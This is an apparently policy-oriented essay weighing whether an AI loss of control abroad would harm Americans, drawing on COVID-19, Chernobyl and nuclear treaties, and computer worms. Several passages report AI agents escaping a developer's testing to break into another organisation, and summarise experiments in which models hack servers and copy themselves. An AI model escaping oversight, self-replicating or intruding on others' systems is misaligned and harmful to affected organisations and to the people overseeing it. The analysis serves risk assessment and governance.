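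Governments also have good reason to fear the consequences of reporting. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa promptly told the world about omicron, a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days the United States restricted travel from eight countries in southern Africa. A government that reported a loss of AI control might expect other countries to ban its models, and its companies might expect lawsuits. This incentive to conceal is one of the closest parallels between the two dangers, and it does not depend on how either spreads.

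Warning is also of little use to a country that isn't ready to act on it. The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first cases of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020. By the end of the year the disease had killed about 350,000 Americans and about 900 South Koreans, although the American population is only about six times as large. South Korea had improved its testing and contact tracing after an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015. Geography and other differences account for some of the gap, but hardly all of it. This is evidence against a fatalistic version of the third premise, because it shows that a danger that starts abroad can reach every country and still do far less harm in one that has prepared.

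The United States and forty other countries proposed fixes to the Regulations, and in 2024 the WHO's members adopted amendments that *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) calls the most significant in two decades. The US government welcomed them at the time, but in July 2025, under a new administration, it rejected them as a threat to American sovereignty. With AI, as with disease, a country could benefit from other countries' warnings and still refuse the rules that would produce them.

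### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In June 2025 a WHO expert group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the data the group needed. *Timeline of lab leaks* records conflicting assessments by American intelligence agencies between 2021 and 2023. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory escape as the virus's true origin. In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) calls that explanation "plausible, though unproven", which fits the evidence better.

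The origin of the virus made no difference to someone who caught it in Ohio. The virus was just as contagious and deadly wherever it came from, and the same masks, tests and vaccines worked against it. This supports the core of the shared-vulnerability argument, that harm to Americans need not depend on where or how an accident began.

The politics, however, depended heavily on the virus's origin. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origin, and the following month China imposed tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. Beijing said it was responding to unfair pricing. Americans were still arguing about the origin six years later. In July 2026 the White House accused Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's chief medical adviser, of promoting a "preferred narrative" of natural origin, according to the Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak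 debate* (2026). That month the federal government also set new limits on dangerous gain-of-function research. Mark Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, traces the limits to the pandemic and to fears of an escape from the Wuhan laboratory, where the United States had helped to fund some of the research.

Some of this was useful, because the cause of a disaster matters to anyone trying to prevent the next one. Preventing a laboratory leak requires different measures from preventing infection by animals in a market. After an AI disaster, people would similarly need to know whether a laboratory had lost control of its AI, a thief had taken the weights or a government had launched an attack.

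People disputed what caused COVID-19, but nobody seriously doubted that the first known outbreak was in Wuhan. After an AI incident, the country where it began might also be unknown, as it was to Hugging Face at first.

The laboratory or government under suspicion would hold much of the evidence. IANS's *Covid victims deserve truth* (2026) relays an argument that China's refusal to cooperate has made it extraordinarily difficult for the United States to determine whether the virus was engineered, whereas Americans could largely establish for themselves what their own agencies had funded. An AI developer's logs could be more informative than any surviving record from Wuhan. OpenAI voluntarily let outside investigators read many of its agents' transcripts within weeks, but a foreign laboratory could refuse to do the same.

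## The comparison with nuclear accidents

People in the nuclear industry say that an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere. They may mean that radioactive fallout crosses borders, or that one bad accident turns the public against nuclear power in every country. Chernobyl had both effects, but the average American received less radiation from it than from a single day of natural exposure. The disaster is therefore good evidence that harm can cross borders, but not that a foreign accident would hurt Americans as badly as anyone else. The comparison is more useful as a guide to how governments and companies, even rivals, can make one another safer.

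### Who speaks of an "AI Chernobyl"

An essay hosted by the University of Southern California applies the saying to fallout, which instruments detected from Finland to South Africa. Plant operators usually use it to describe an accident's effect on their industry. In a statement for the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO, 2026) wrote that the accident had shown "how an event at any one plant affects the entire industry".

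Suppose a Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI system and all the damage stayed in China. Frightened American voters might still demand a ban on similar systems at home. That would be an "accident everywhere" in the nuclear operators' sense, and it could cost American companies and their customers a great deal. Representative Tokuda asked about a different danger, in which the runaway system itself harms Americans.

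In *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) warns that one large disaster could destroy public trust, stall innovation and leave the United States behind its competitors. Drexel and Kelley, also published by CNAS (2023), argue that China is accident-prone and use Chernobyl to show what can happen when a government in a hurry neglects safety. Their argument is about where an accident is likely and implies little about who would suffer.

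Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closer to combining the two meanings when he spoke to Wired about a 2026 conference in Beijing. He said that AI's risks cross national borders and that almost everyone in the field agrees AI must not have a "Chernobyl moment". *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), an article about the interview in the Polish outlet Spider's Web, notes that he did not say what kind of event would qualify, and interprets the phrase as meaning both a catastrophe and a lasting loss of trust.

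Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, uses "Chernobyl" in yet another sense, to mean a shock that makes leaders act. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him telling the Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He was imagining an attack on energy systems that cut power or brought down the financial system for a long time. He thought the world would recover and its leaders would take notice. The attacker might be an AI system acting alone or one following human orders, so his forecast covers misuse as well as loss of control.

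### How far the harm from Chernobyl reached

On 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. They had let reactor number four fall to a low, unstable power level and had withdrawn nearly all its control rods. At 1:23 a.m. they pressed the emergency shutdown button. As the rods went in, their graphite tips briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. The power surged and the reactor exploded.

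Soviet engineers had noticed this flaw at another plant in 1983 but had not fixed it. The Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl* blames the accident on bad design, broken procedures, pressure to produce power and the lack of an independent regulator. It adds that the organisations that designed the reactor also worked on nuclear weapons and applied the same extreme secrecy to civilian plants.

On the morning of 28 April, a worker at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl, set off a radiation alarm. The staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. When other Swedish stations reported similar readings and the wind direction suggested a source in the Soviet Union, Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none. That evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a short statement admitting the accident.

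The UN's scientific committee on radiation later estimated the average doses people had received in millisieverts, a unit that reflects the likely effect of radiation on the body. Natural sources give an average American about 3 millisieverts a year. The American figure below comes from separate estimates based on the fallout that reached the United States.

| Group | Approximate number of people | Average dose from the accident (millisieverts) |
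|---|---|---|
| Recovery workers | 530,000 | 120 |
| People evacuated in 1986 | 115,000 | 30 |
| Residents of Belarus, Ukraine and the affected parts of Russia | 98 million | 1.3 |
| Residents of most other European countries | 500 million | 0.3 |
| Americans | 240 million | A few thousandths |

The average dose from Chernobyl in the rest of Europe equalled about five weeks of natural radiation, and the average dose in the United States equalled less than a day. Lynn Anspaugh, Robert Catlin and Marvin Goldman estimated in Science in 1988 that 97 per cent of the total human exposure would occur in Europe and the western Soviet Union.

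These averages hide the worst of the harm. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid gland, and children who drank contaminated milk received much larger doses there. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people in the three worst-affected countries who had been children or teenagers at the time of the accident, which caused many of these cancers. The authorities also forced some 350,000 people to leave their homes, according to Amano's *IAEA Director General's Statement Marking 30th Anniversary of Chernobyl Accident*. Rain brought down more fallout in some places than in others, so contamination did not fall steadily with distance. Some British hill farmers, more than 2,000 kilometres away, faced restrictions on selling their sheep until 2012.

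Poland's response shows how much a neighbour could do without Moscow's help. Polish scientists detected the radioactivity on 28 April, and the next day the government began giving out ordinary iodine, which fills the thyroid and keeps it from absorbing the radioactive kind. More than ten million children received it. Earlier notice would have made the iodine more effective, because it works best when taken before exposure.

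Chernobyl supports the second premise of the shared-vulnerability argument, that harm crosses borders. It gives little support to the third, that Americans could not keep the harm out, because distance protected them before they had done anything.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the strong containment building around the reactor held nearly all the radioactive material. By official estimates, the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 0.01 millisieverts, which is slightly more than a day's natural radiation and more than the average American later received from Chernobyl.

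The Three Mile Island accident sent no dangerous fallout abroad, but it hurt the nuclear industry in other countries. CNAS cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. According to the same account, countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it.

Those figures probably make the accidents look more decisive than they were. In *The post-Chernobyl outlook for nuclear power* (1986), Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, agreed that Three Mile Island had slowed nuclear power but said that a recession and weaker demand for electricity had mattered more. Chernobyl's effect was easier to see, since the Finnish and Dutch governments had been close to approving new plants and put off their decisions within weeks of the accident. In 1987, according to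 the Los Angeles Times' *Atomic Agency Chief Upbeat on Nuclear Safety*, Blix called the disaster a blow to the industry but not a fatal one. More than 460 reactors are running today.

An AI accident that did little damage could have similar political effects. The attack on Hugging Face was much closer to Three Mile Island than to Chernobyl in the harm it did.

### The treaties that followed

Blix went to Moscow and Chernobyl in early May 1986. According to the IAEA, its board had agreed by the end of the month on a programme that led to two treaties. Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

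The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a government to tell other countries "forthwith" about an accident that may send a significant amount of radioactivity into them. The government can notify them directly or through the IAEA, and must say what happened, when and where. It must then promptly pass on any information that could help them limit the harm. The duty covers military reactors as well as civilian ones, but reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

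The Convention on Assistance lets a government ask other countries or the IAEA for experts and equipment in an emergency. Those it asks must quickly say whether they can provide them, but they need not agree to help. Blix expected this treaty to matter most to countries with small nuclear programmes, since the Soviet Union and other large nuclear states had more resources of their own.

Neither treaty provides for inspections or fines. If two governments disagree about what a treaty requires, they can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a country may opt out of both when it joins, and several nuclear states have. This weakness became clear in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The levels were harmless, and no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where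 Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility, and neither treaty provided a way to compel an admission.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994, aims to prevent accidents at civilian power plants. Each member must have safety laws, a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, regular safety assessments and emergency plans. If an unsafe plant can't be improved, the government must plan to close it as soon as practically possible, although it may consider its energy needs. The main means of enforcement is a review meeting every three years or so, where members report on their progress and other governments question them. In 1986 Blix already thought compulsory international safety inspections were unlikely. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Switzerland proposed adding stricter design rules to the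 treaty, but in 2015 the members settled for a declaration that was not legally binding.

Compensation remained weak too. The Peace Palace Library notes that Chernobyl exposed gaps in nuclear liability law. The Soviet Union paid nothing to foreign farmers who lost crops or livestock. An AI treaty modelled on these agreements would therefore give governments earlier warning and a place to question one another, but it would not by itself stop a reckless laboratory or compensate its victims.

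### Why operators policed one another

After Three Mile Island, American power companies began to police themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979 and which sends teams to inspect its members' plants. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any American plant could ruin them all, so each had a stake in how carefully the others worked.

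That shared interest would not have been enough without pressure. INPO rates every plant, and chief executives learn at a private meeting how their own plants compare with the rest. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A federal regulator backs this system with its power to close plants.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants was essential at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, had warned the company that ran the plant about poor management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down. INPO then told the company's board that senior managers were to blame, and the top executives left. The case is evidence that self-regulation works best when companies fear harsher action from a regulator.

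Operators in other countries followed after Chernobyl. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) dates its founding to a meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989, and its teams carried out their first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. Its chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that the industry had realised it could not risk leaving any station isolated. WANO's members share reports of what has gone wrong and let experts from other companies examine their plants. The findings are confidential and WANO cannot order anyone to act on them, so it relies on members wanting their colleagues' respect and on national regulators.

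In an October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj borrows Rees's idea and recommends the nuclear industry as a model. He writes that AI companies increasingly see that they are "hostages of one another", but also that if one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. The power companies Rees studied did not face that pressure, because most were regional monopolies and could help each other run reactors safely without losing customers.

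AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and a visitor who inspected a laboratory's safety could learn a great deal about its unreleased models. American and Chinese companies would have more reason to distrust each other because their governments are also rivals. Soviet and Western operators joined WANO before the Cold War had ended, which is some evidence that such rivalry doesn't always prevent cooperation. Even so, AI companies would find it easier to exchange accounts of accidents than to open their laboratories to one another.

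### Accidents with nuclear weapons

No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, although several have come close. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, which failed to go off. Bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium on the territory of friendly countries.

A false alarm could do far more damage, because a government might respond to an attack that had never happened. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet strike. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. The Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* argues that a machine in his place would have started a war. That would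 depend on how its designers had set it up, but a machine could act on a false report. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Each superpower had a reason to want the other's nuclear weapons to be safe from accident and misuse, because the weapons endangered both. The best-known example concerns the *permissive action link*, a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. They explain that both sides gained from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks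 were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, and an academic journal printed it the next year. American officials hoped that Moscow would take the same precaution. Soviet readers could learn from the speech what the locks did and why they were useful, but it is not evidence that anyone handed over blueprints or working devices. It is unclear how much the Americans influenced the locks that the Soviet Union later built.

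After 2001 the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not share its own weapon locks, which by then were much more advanced. American officials worried that sharing them might break the law or reveal secrets, while Pakistani officials feared that an American device might contain a hidden off switch. A Chinese laboratory might have the same fear about American safety software.

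In AI, it is also harder to help a rival with safety alone. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety methods also make AI models more capable, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. They suggest that a country could still share a method that reliably made a system less likely to copy itself without permission, provided that it revealed nothing sensitive. They think research on how to verify a rival's activities is among the more suitable areas for joint work. The example of the launch locks supports this kind of selective help, and McNaughton's speech is a precedent for giving it without a treaty or much trust.

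### Where the comparison breaks down

A damaged reactor stays where it is and releases a limited amount of radioactive material, which then disperses and decays. Radioactive iodine, for example, decays by half every eight days, so less than a thousandth remains after 80 days. An AI system can send commands to another continent with no loss of effect, and if it copies itself, there can be more to clean up over time. Distance from the United States does not slow its spread, though a scarcity of suitable chips may.

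Radioactive fallout can also be detected and traced from abroad. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout within about two days, and its composition and the wind direction helped to show where it came from. Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had broken in. The Soviet government, unlike OpenAI, knew about its own accident, so a duty to notify would have applied from the first morning.

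Engineers understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understands why an AI agent turns against its instructions. But they learned a lot of it from accidents, and their earlier confidence was partly misplaced. Blix recalled that before Chernobyl the industry was proud of 3,800 *reactor-years*, meaning years of operation added up over all reactors, without a large release. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that after n years without an accident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n a year:

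3 ÷ 3,800 ≈ 0.0008 accidents per reactor-year

With about 370 reactors running, the nuclear industry's record could not rule out a rate of about 0.29 large accidents a year, or one every three and a half years, though it did not show that the rate was that high. AI laboratories have much shorter records and replace their models every few months, so their past success is even weaker evidence about the next system.

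Some of the differences make AI less dangerous. OpenAI switched off its agents, whereas workers at Chernobyl could not switch off the burning reactor, and the land around it is still contaminated. An AI laboratory is also like a power station in being a fixed place with identifiable managers, as long as the AI system runs only on its developer's computers. A former safety lead at OpenAI relied on this similarity in October 2026 when calling for nuclear-style regulation. According to Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026), the former employee wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before companies release frontier models. The advice suits the problem, but it would also have to cover internal testing, because OpenAI's agents escaped before any release.

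### Building the institutions before a disaster

The nuclear record seems to support Hinton's expectation that leaders act only after a shock. American companies founded INPO after Three Mile Island, and the notification treaty and WANO came after Chernobyl. If AI follows the same course, effective rules will come only after many people have been hurt. Waiting for such a disaster would be a bad plan in any case, and a far worse one if the world could not recover from it.

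However, the treaties of 1986 built on earlier work. After Three Mile Island, the IAEA drew up voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting releases that might cross borders, and it had published both by early 1985. Governments made them binding only after Chernobyl, but negotiators then had a text to work from, which helps to explain how they finished in five months. The IAEA was also already sending safety teams to plants whose governments invited them. The founding of INPO after Three Mile Island is encouraging too. That accident caused no deaths that investigators could identify, so a frightening event can sometimes be enough to prompt action even when it does little harm.

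Governments could similarly draft an AI notification agreement now. They would have to decide which events to report, which is harder than it was for reactors because AI has no equivalent of a radiation reading. They could start with clear cases, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's computers or copying its own weights outside its developer's control. They could also name the officials who would receive reports and practise sending them. None of this would require a government to reveal how its models work.

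Inspection by competitors will probably take longer. The power companies accepted it when they had little to lose by sharing, their insurer rewarded good ratings, and a regulator could shut them down. AI companies have more to lose by sharing, but governments could create the other two conditions by requiring insurance and letting a regulator stop dangerous tests. An American law could do both for American laboratories without waiting for China.

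## The comparison with computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. Worms are the closest of the three comparisons because an AI system is also software. Both can cross a border in a fraction of a second and get into computers through flaws in other programs or through stolen passwords. One worm released abroad cost four American companies more than a billion dollars, which is good evidence that harm from software can reach the United States. But past worms were small programs with fixed methods, and none came close to threatening a country's survival.

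### The Morris worm and Slammer

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released an experimental program from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Spafford explained in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the program broke into other machines through flaws in the utility programs of some versions of Unix, an operating system. *The Morris Worm*, an anniversary account, estimates that within 24 hours it had hit about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Other estimates are as low as 3,000.

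Morris had not meant the worm to spread so fast. According to Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack*, the program checked whether a computer already had a copy, but 14 per cent of the time it added another one anyway. The extra copies slowed the machines, and some machines stopped working. A message about the worm went out, but most experts were too busy fighting the worm to notice it. Researchers took about 72 hours to end the outbreak. The worm damaged no files, but court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* put the cost of cleaning up at $200 to $53,000 per site.

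This is the closest any of the famous worms came to a loss of control, because the program did something its author had not intended and could not quickly stop. The cause was an ordinary misjudgement in a simple piece of code.

Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had issued a fix six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 65,536 after 16 doublings, in a little over two minutes:

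16 × 8.5 = 136 seconds

Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic clogged the networks. Even so, it reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

Slammer had no instructions to damage anything and did harm only by overloading networks and databases. Yet the researchers' report, as quoted by IT World Canada, listed cancelled flights, interference with elections and failures of cash machines. Some of those machines were Bank of America's, according to CU Times' *Fifteen minutes of infamy* (2003). Nobody has publicly identified the author, so the country of origin is still unknown. The worm spread too quickly for people to respond effectively, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, so a warning from a foreign government would have been of little use.

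### WannaCry and NotPetya

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. One of them, EternalBlue, could break into Windows computers without their users doing anything. By the end of June, attackers had used it in two worms.

The first was WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's National Audit Office, reports that the worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May. The attackers, whom the US government later linked to North Korea, had not singled out Britain's National Health Service. But the worm disrupted more than a third of the service's trusts in England, which run hospitals and other care, and led to at least 6,900 cancelled appointments, according to the BBC's *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry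 ransomware attack*.

WannaCry checked whether a certain meaningless web address existed and, if it did, left the computer's files alone. About seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address for a small fee. This greatly slowed the damage around the world but did not end it at once, because some infected computers could not reach the address. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimate with little confidence that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage.

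Russian military intelligence released NotPetya on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian banks, companies and government bodies. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how it entered their networks through a Ukrainian accounting program that many firms used to report their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but the attackers had no way to unlock the files. NotPetya could infect a computer that lacked Microsoft's fix for the EternalBlue exploit, collect passwords there, and use them to enter computers that had the fix. A company that had updated nearly all its machines could therefore still lose most of them.

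Foreign companies caught NotPetya through their Ukrainian offices. Crosignani and colleagues collected the losses that eight large companies reported, including these American and Danish ones:

| Company | Country | Reported loss | What stopped or slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | United States | $670 million | Drug manufacturing, research and sales |
| FedEx | United States | $400 million | European deliveries |
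| Maersk | Denmark | $300 million | Shipping and port terminals |
| Mondelez | United States | $180 million | Food distribution |
| Nuance | United States | $92 million | Transcription for hospitals |

The four American firms, two British companies and a German one lost about $1.8 billion in total, and the American firms bore nearly three-quarters of it. Merck could not supply vaccines to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By a conservative estimate, the victims' customers lost a further $7.3 billion, four times as much as the victims themselves.

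That count leaves out Ukrainian and Russian firms. The worm also reached Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, which said it had switched to a backup system and kept producing oil.

### Where the code came from and whom it hurt

NotPetya hurt companies in the country that launched it, and it hurt Americans with the help of a tool their own government had built. A hostile state that can take a dangerous program from a rival does not have to invent one. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an American model whose weights someone stole or leaked. If another country then lost control of a copy, it would be hard to say whether the danger had come from that country or from the United States.

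The attackers' choice of target still made a difference. A Ukrainian official claimed that NotPetya had wiped a tenth of the country's computers, and the security firm ESET estimated that Ukraine suffered 80 per cent of the damage, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). But Ukraine's finance minister put the national loss at 0.5 per cent of the economy, or about $560 million, far less than the roughly $9 billion that Crosignani and colleagues attribute to eight foreign companies and their customers. Halstead and Righetti consider the minister's figure unreliable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a country can bear much of the financial cost of an attack aimed at another.

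A connection to an infected network exposed a company, however far the company was from Kyiv. This is strong support for the claim that harm would cross borders, but not for the strong reading of the argument.

The attack's origin also affected how governments responded. The White House blamed Russia on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and warned of "international consequences", as RFE/RL's *U.S. Blames Russia For 'Destructive' 2017 Cyberattack, Vows 'Consequences'* (2018) reports. The companies had long since rebuilt their systems by then, so the attribution came too late to limit the damage, though it could help deter future attacks.

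### Size, hardware and traces

Weaver, Staniford and colleagues reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* that Slammer was only 404 bytes long, so the whole worm fitted into a single packet of internet traffic. The larger of the two self-copying models compared earlier had about 119 gigabytes of weights, nearly 300 million times as much. Slammer could also run on any computer with the vulnerable software, without special chips.

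Moving so much data leaves traces, as do heavy use of AI chips and the search for new targets. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that companies that work with AI make similar transfers every day, so an administrator might not find one suspicious. The paper also cites a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. Each copy in its tests took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, so ten days would allow at least 240 rounds of copying, although suitable machines would run out much sooner.

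The old worms were hard to miss because they slowed computers down or displayed a ransom demand. Victims in many countries noticed within hours, so Americans did not depend on a foreign government to tell them about an outbreak. Americans would lose this advantage if an AI system stayed hidden while it spread.

They also did not depend on a foreign government to stop the worms. Any owner could install a patch, and one researcher slowed WannaCry for everybody. A patch works well against a worm that always uses the same flaw, but a capable AI system could look for another way in. Not every weakness is a software bug. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave the examples of a reused password and a badly configured database in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026).

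### AI-driven worms in the laboratory

Research in 2025 and 2026 has begun to narrow these differences. In a 2025 experiment, an open-weight model copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the second machine. The tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* required the models to break in first. In one test, a model that runs on a single AI chip spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. It did so after one instruction from a person and exploited a different kind of flaw each time.

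The same model succeeded in about a third of its attempts against the first target when it did not refuse the task. An outbreak grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. At that success rate, a copy would need more than three attempts on suitable machines before somebody removed it. More capable models did much better, and improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of its attempts, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 per cent. The Claude models were copying an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights.

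These were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and the researchers told the models where to find the flaw. The paper suggests that the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding servers that are both vulnerable and equipped with AI chips.

Papernot's team built the experimental worm mentioned earlier, which needs fewer such servers. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, some infected machines ran the AI model and did the reasoning for copies on weaker devices. In 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to about 20 machines on average. It also read public security notices and exploited three flaws that became known after the model's training ended.

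The worm was much slower than its predecessors. It took about five days to reach half the network, and at first the number of copies rose at a roughly steady rate instead of doubling. More than half of its attempts to exploit a flaw failed, mostly because the model wrote faulty code. The conditions favoured the worm, since every machine had at least one weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. But the team used a small model and deliberately did nothing to hide the worm.

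*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can avoid detection. Defenders could still stop the spread by separating networks, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and installing patches. Import AI suggests that people may also need to release their own AI agents to act like white blood cells, an idea similar to the rival programs that Vermeer considered.

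Cheap household devices could eventually remove much of the hardware obstacle. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Arntz (2026) explains in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* that the company ran a small model across 15 linked television boxes and separately tested whether AI agents could take over simulated ones. Anthropic found no model both small enough to run on such devices and capable enough to spread among them, but it projects that one could exist by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

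In all these experiments people told the AI to spread, so the results show its abilities but not whether it would spread unprompted. Papernot told the news agency AFP, in the interview that eNCA republished, that a human launches such a worm. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations, even as models became much better at the skills involved. For now, this research is stronger evidence about misuse than about loss of control, but a system that had escaped for some other reason could use the same abilities.

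### Could a worm threaten a nation?

People brought every major worm under control, usually within days, and no country came close to collapse. Even Ukraine, NotPetya's intended victim, lost well under 1 per cent of a year's output, if its finance minister's estimate was roughly right. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry or NotPetya could have done about $100 billion of damage. If all of it had fallen on the United States, that would have been about half a per cent of the American economy in 2017. They also find that individual hackers often launched large worms between 1998 and 2005, and that such attacks became rarer as security improved.

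This record is a good reason to doubt that an AI system would be catastrophic merely because it could copy itself. It gives less reason to think people would cope well with a more capable system. Luck limited the damage in 2017. WannaCry contained an off switch that a stranger could use, and NotPetya was designed to spread within networks rather than freely between them. Maersk recovered its records partly because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server that held a copy. The old worms also could not choose new targets or respond to a defence, so their history does not show how well people would handle an opponent that can.

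The shared-vulnerability argument does not require a threat to national survival. NotPetya did roughly $10 billion in damage, several times the threshold that separates a Deviation from a Bounded loss of control on Stix and colleagues' scale. An AI accident abroad that cost Americans as much would be a serious harm, but the country could absorb it.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

An AI system that can find flaws in software helps both the people who maintain the software and the people who attack it. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to gain more at first, because AI can help developers write patches faster but does less to get users to install them, and attackers can exploit the delay. They think it plausible that 90 per cent of users of popular software now install a patch within two weeks to three months. After 6 to 12 months the advantage may pass to defenders, because developers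 can use the same AI to remove flaws before they release new software.

Owners seem to install patches faster than they used to. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took about 100 days. In 2021, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange email servers, owners patched 80 per cent of the servers within ten days and more than 92 per cent within 23 days. Halstead and Righetti think the attacks probably made those owners quicker than usual. Even a ten-day delay could matter, because the Toronto team's worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts against machines with newly published flaws.

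AI does more for attackers than help them find flaws faster. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) concludes that AI helps them less by writing code to exploit flaws than by making the whole attack faster, broader and cheaper.

One way to help defenders is to let them use a new model before everyone else. Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of security experts and experienced forecasters about a four-month head start. The typical respondent thought it would reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months would be enough.

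## When the country of origin matters

An unpatched American computer is just as vulnerable to an AI system from California as to one from China. The strong reading of the shared-vulnerability argument goes further and says the country of origin doesn't matter to Americans. To test it, suppose the same system escapes from a laboratory in California in one case and one in Shenzhen in the other. Both times it starts on the laboratory's computers, breaks into the networks of American hospitals and tries to set up copies on rented servers. It does the same damage per day, so any difference in outcome must come from how soon people stop it and how governments react.

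### The same escape from two places

The hospitals might notice the system before either laboratory did. OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face only after the victim had shut the agents out, and the Chinese team behind ROME learned of its agent's behaviour from a firewall. The 2026 incidents give no reason to think that staff in California would notice sooner.

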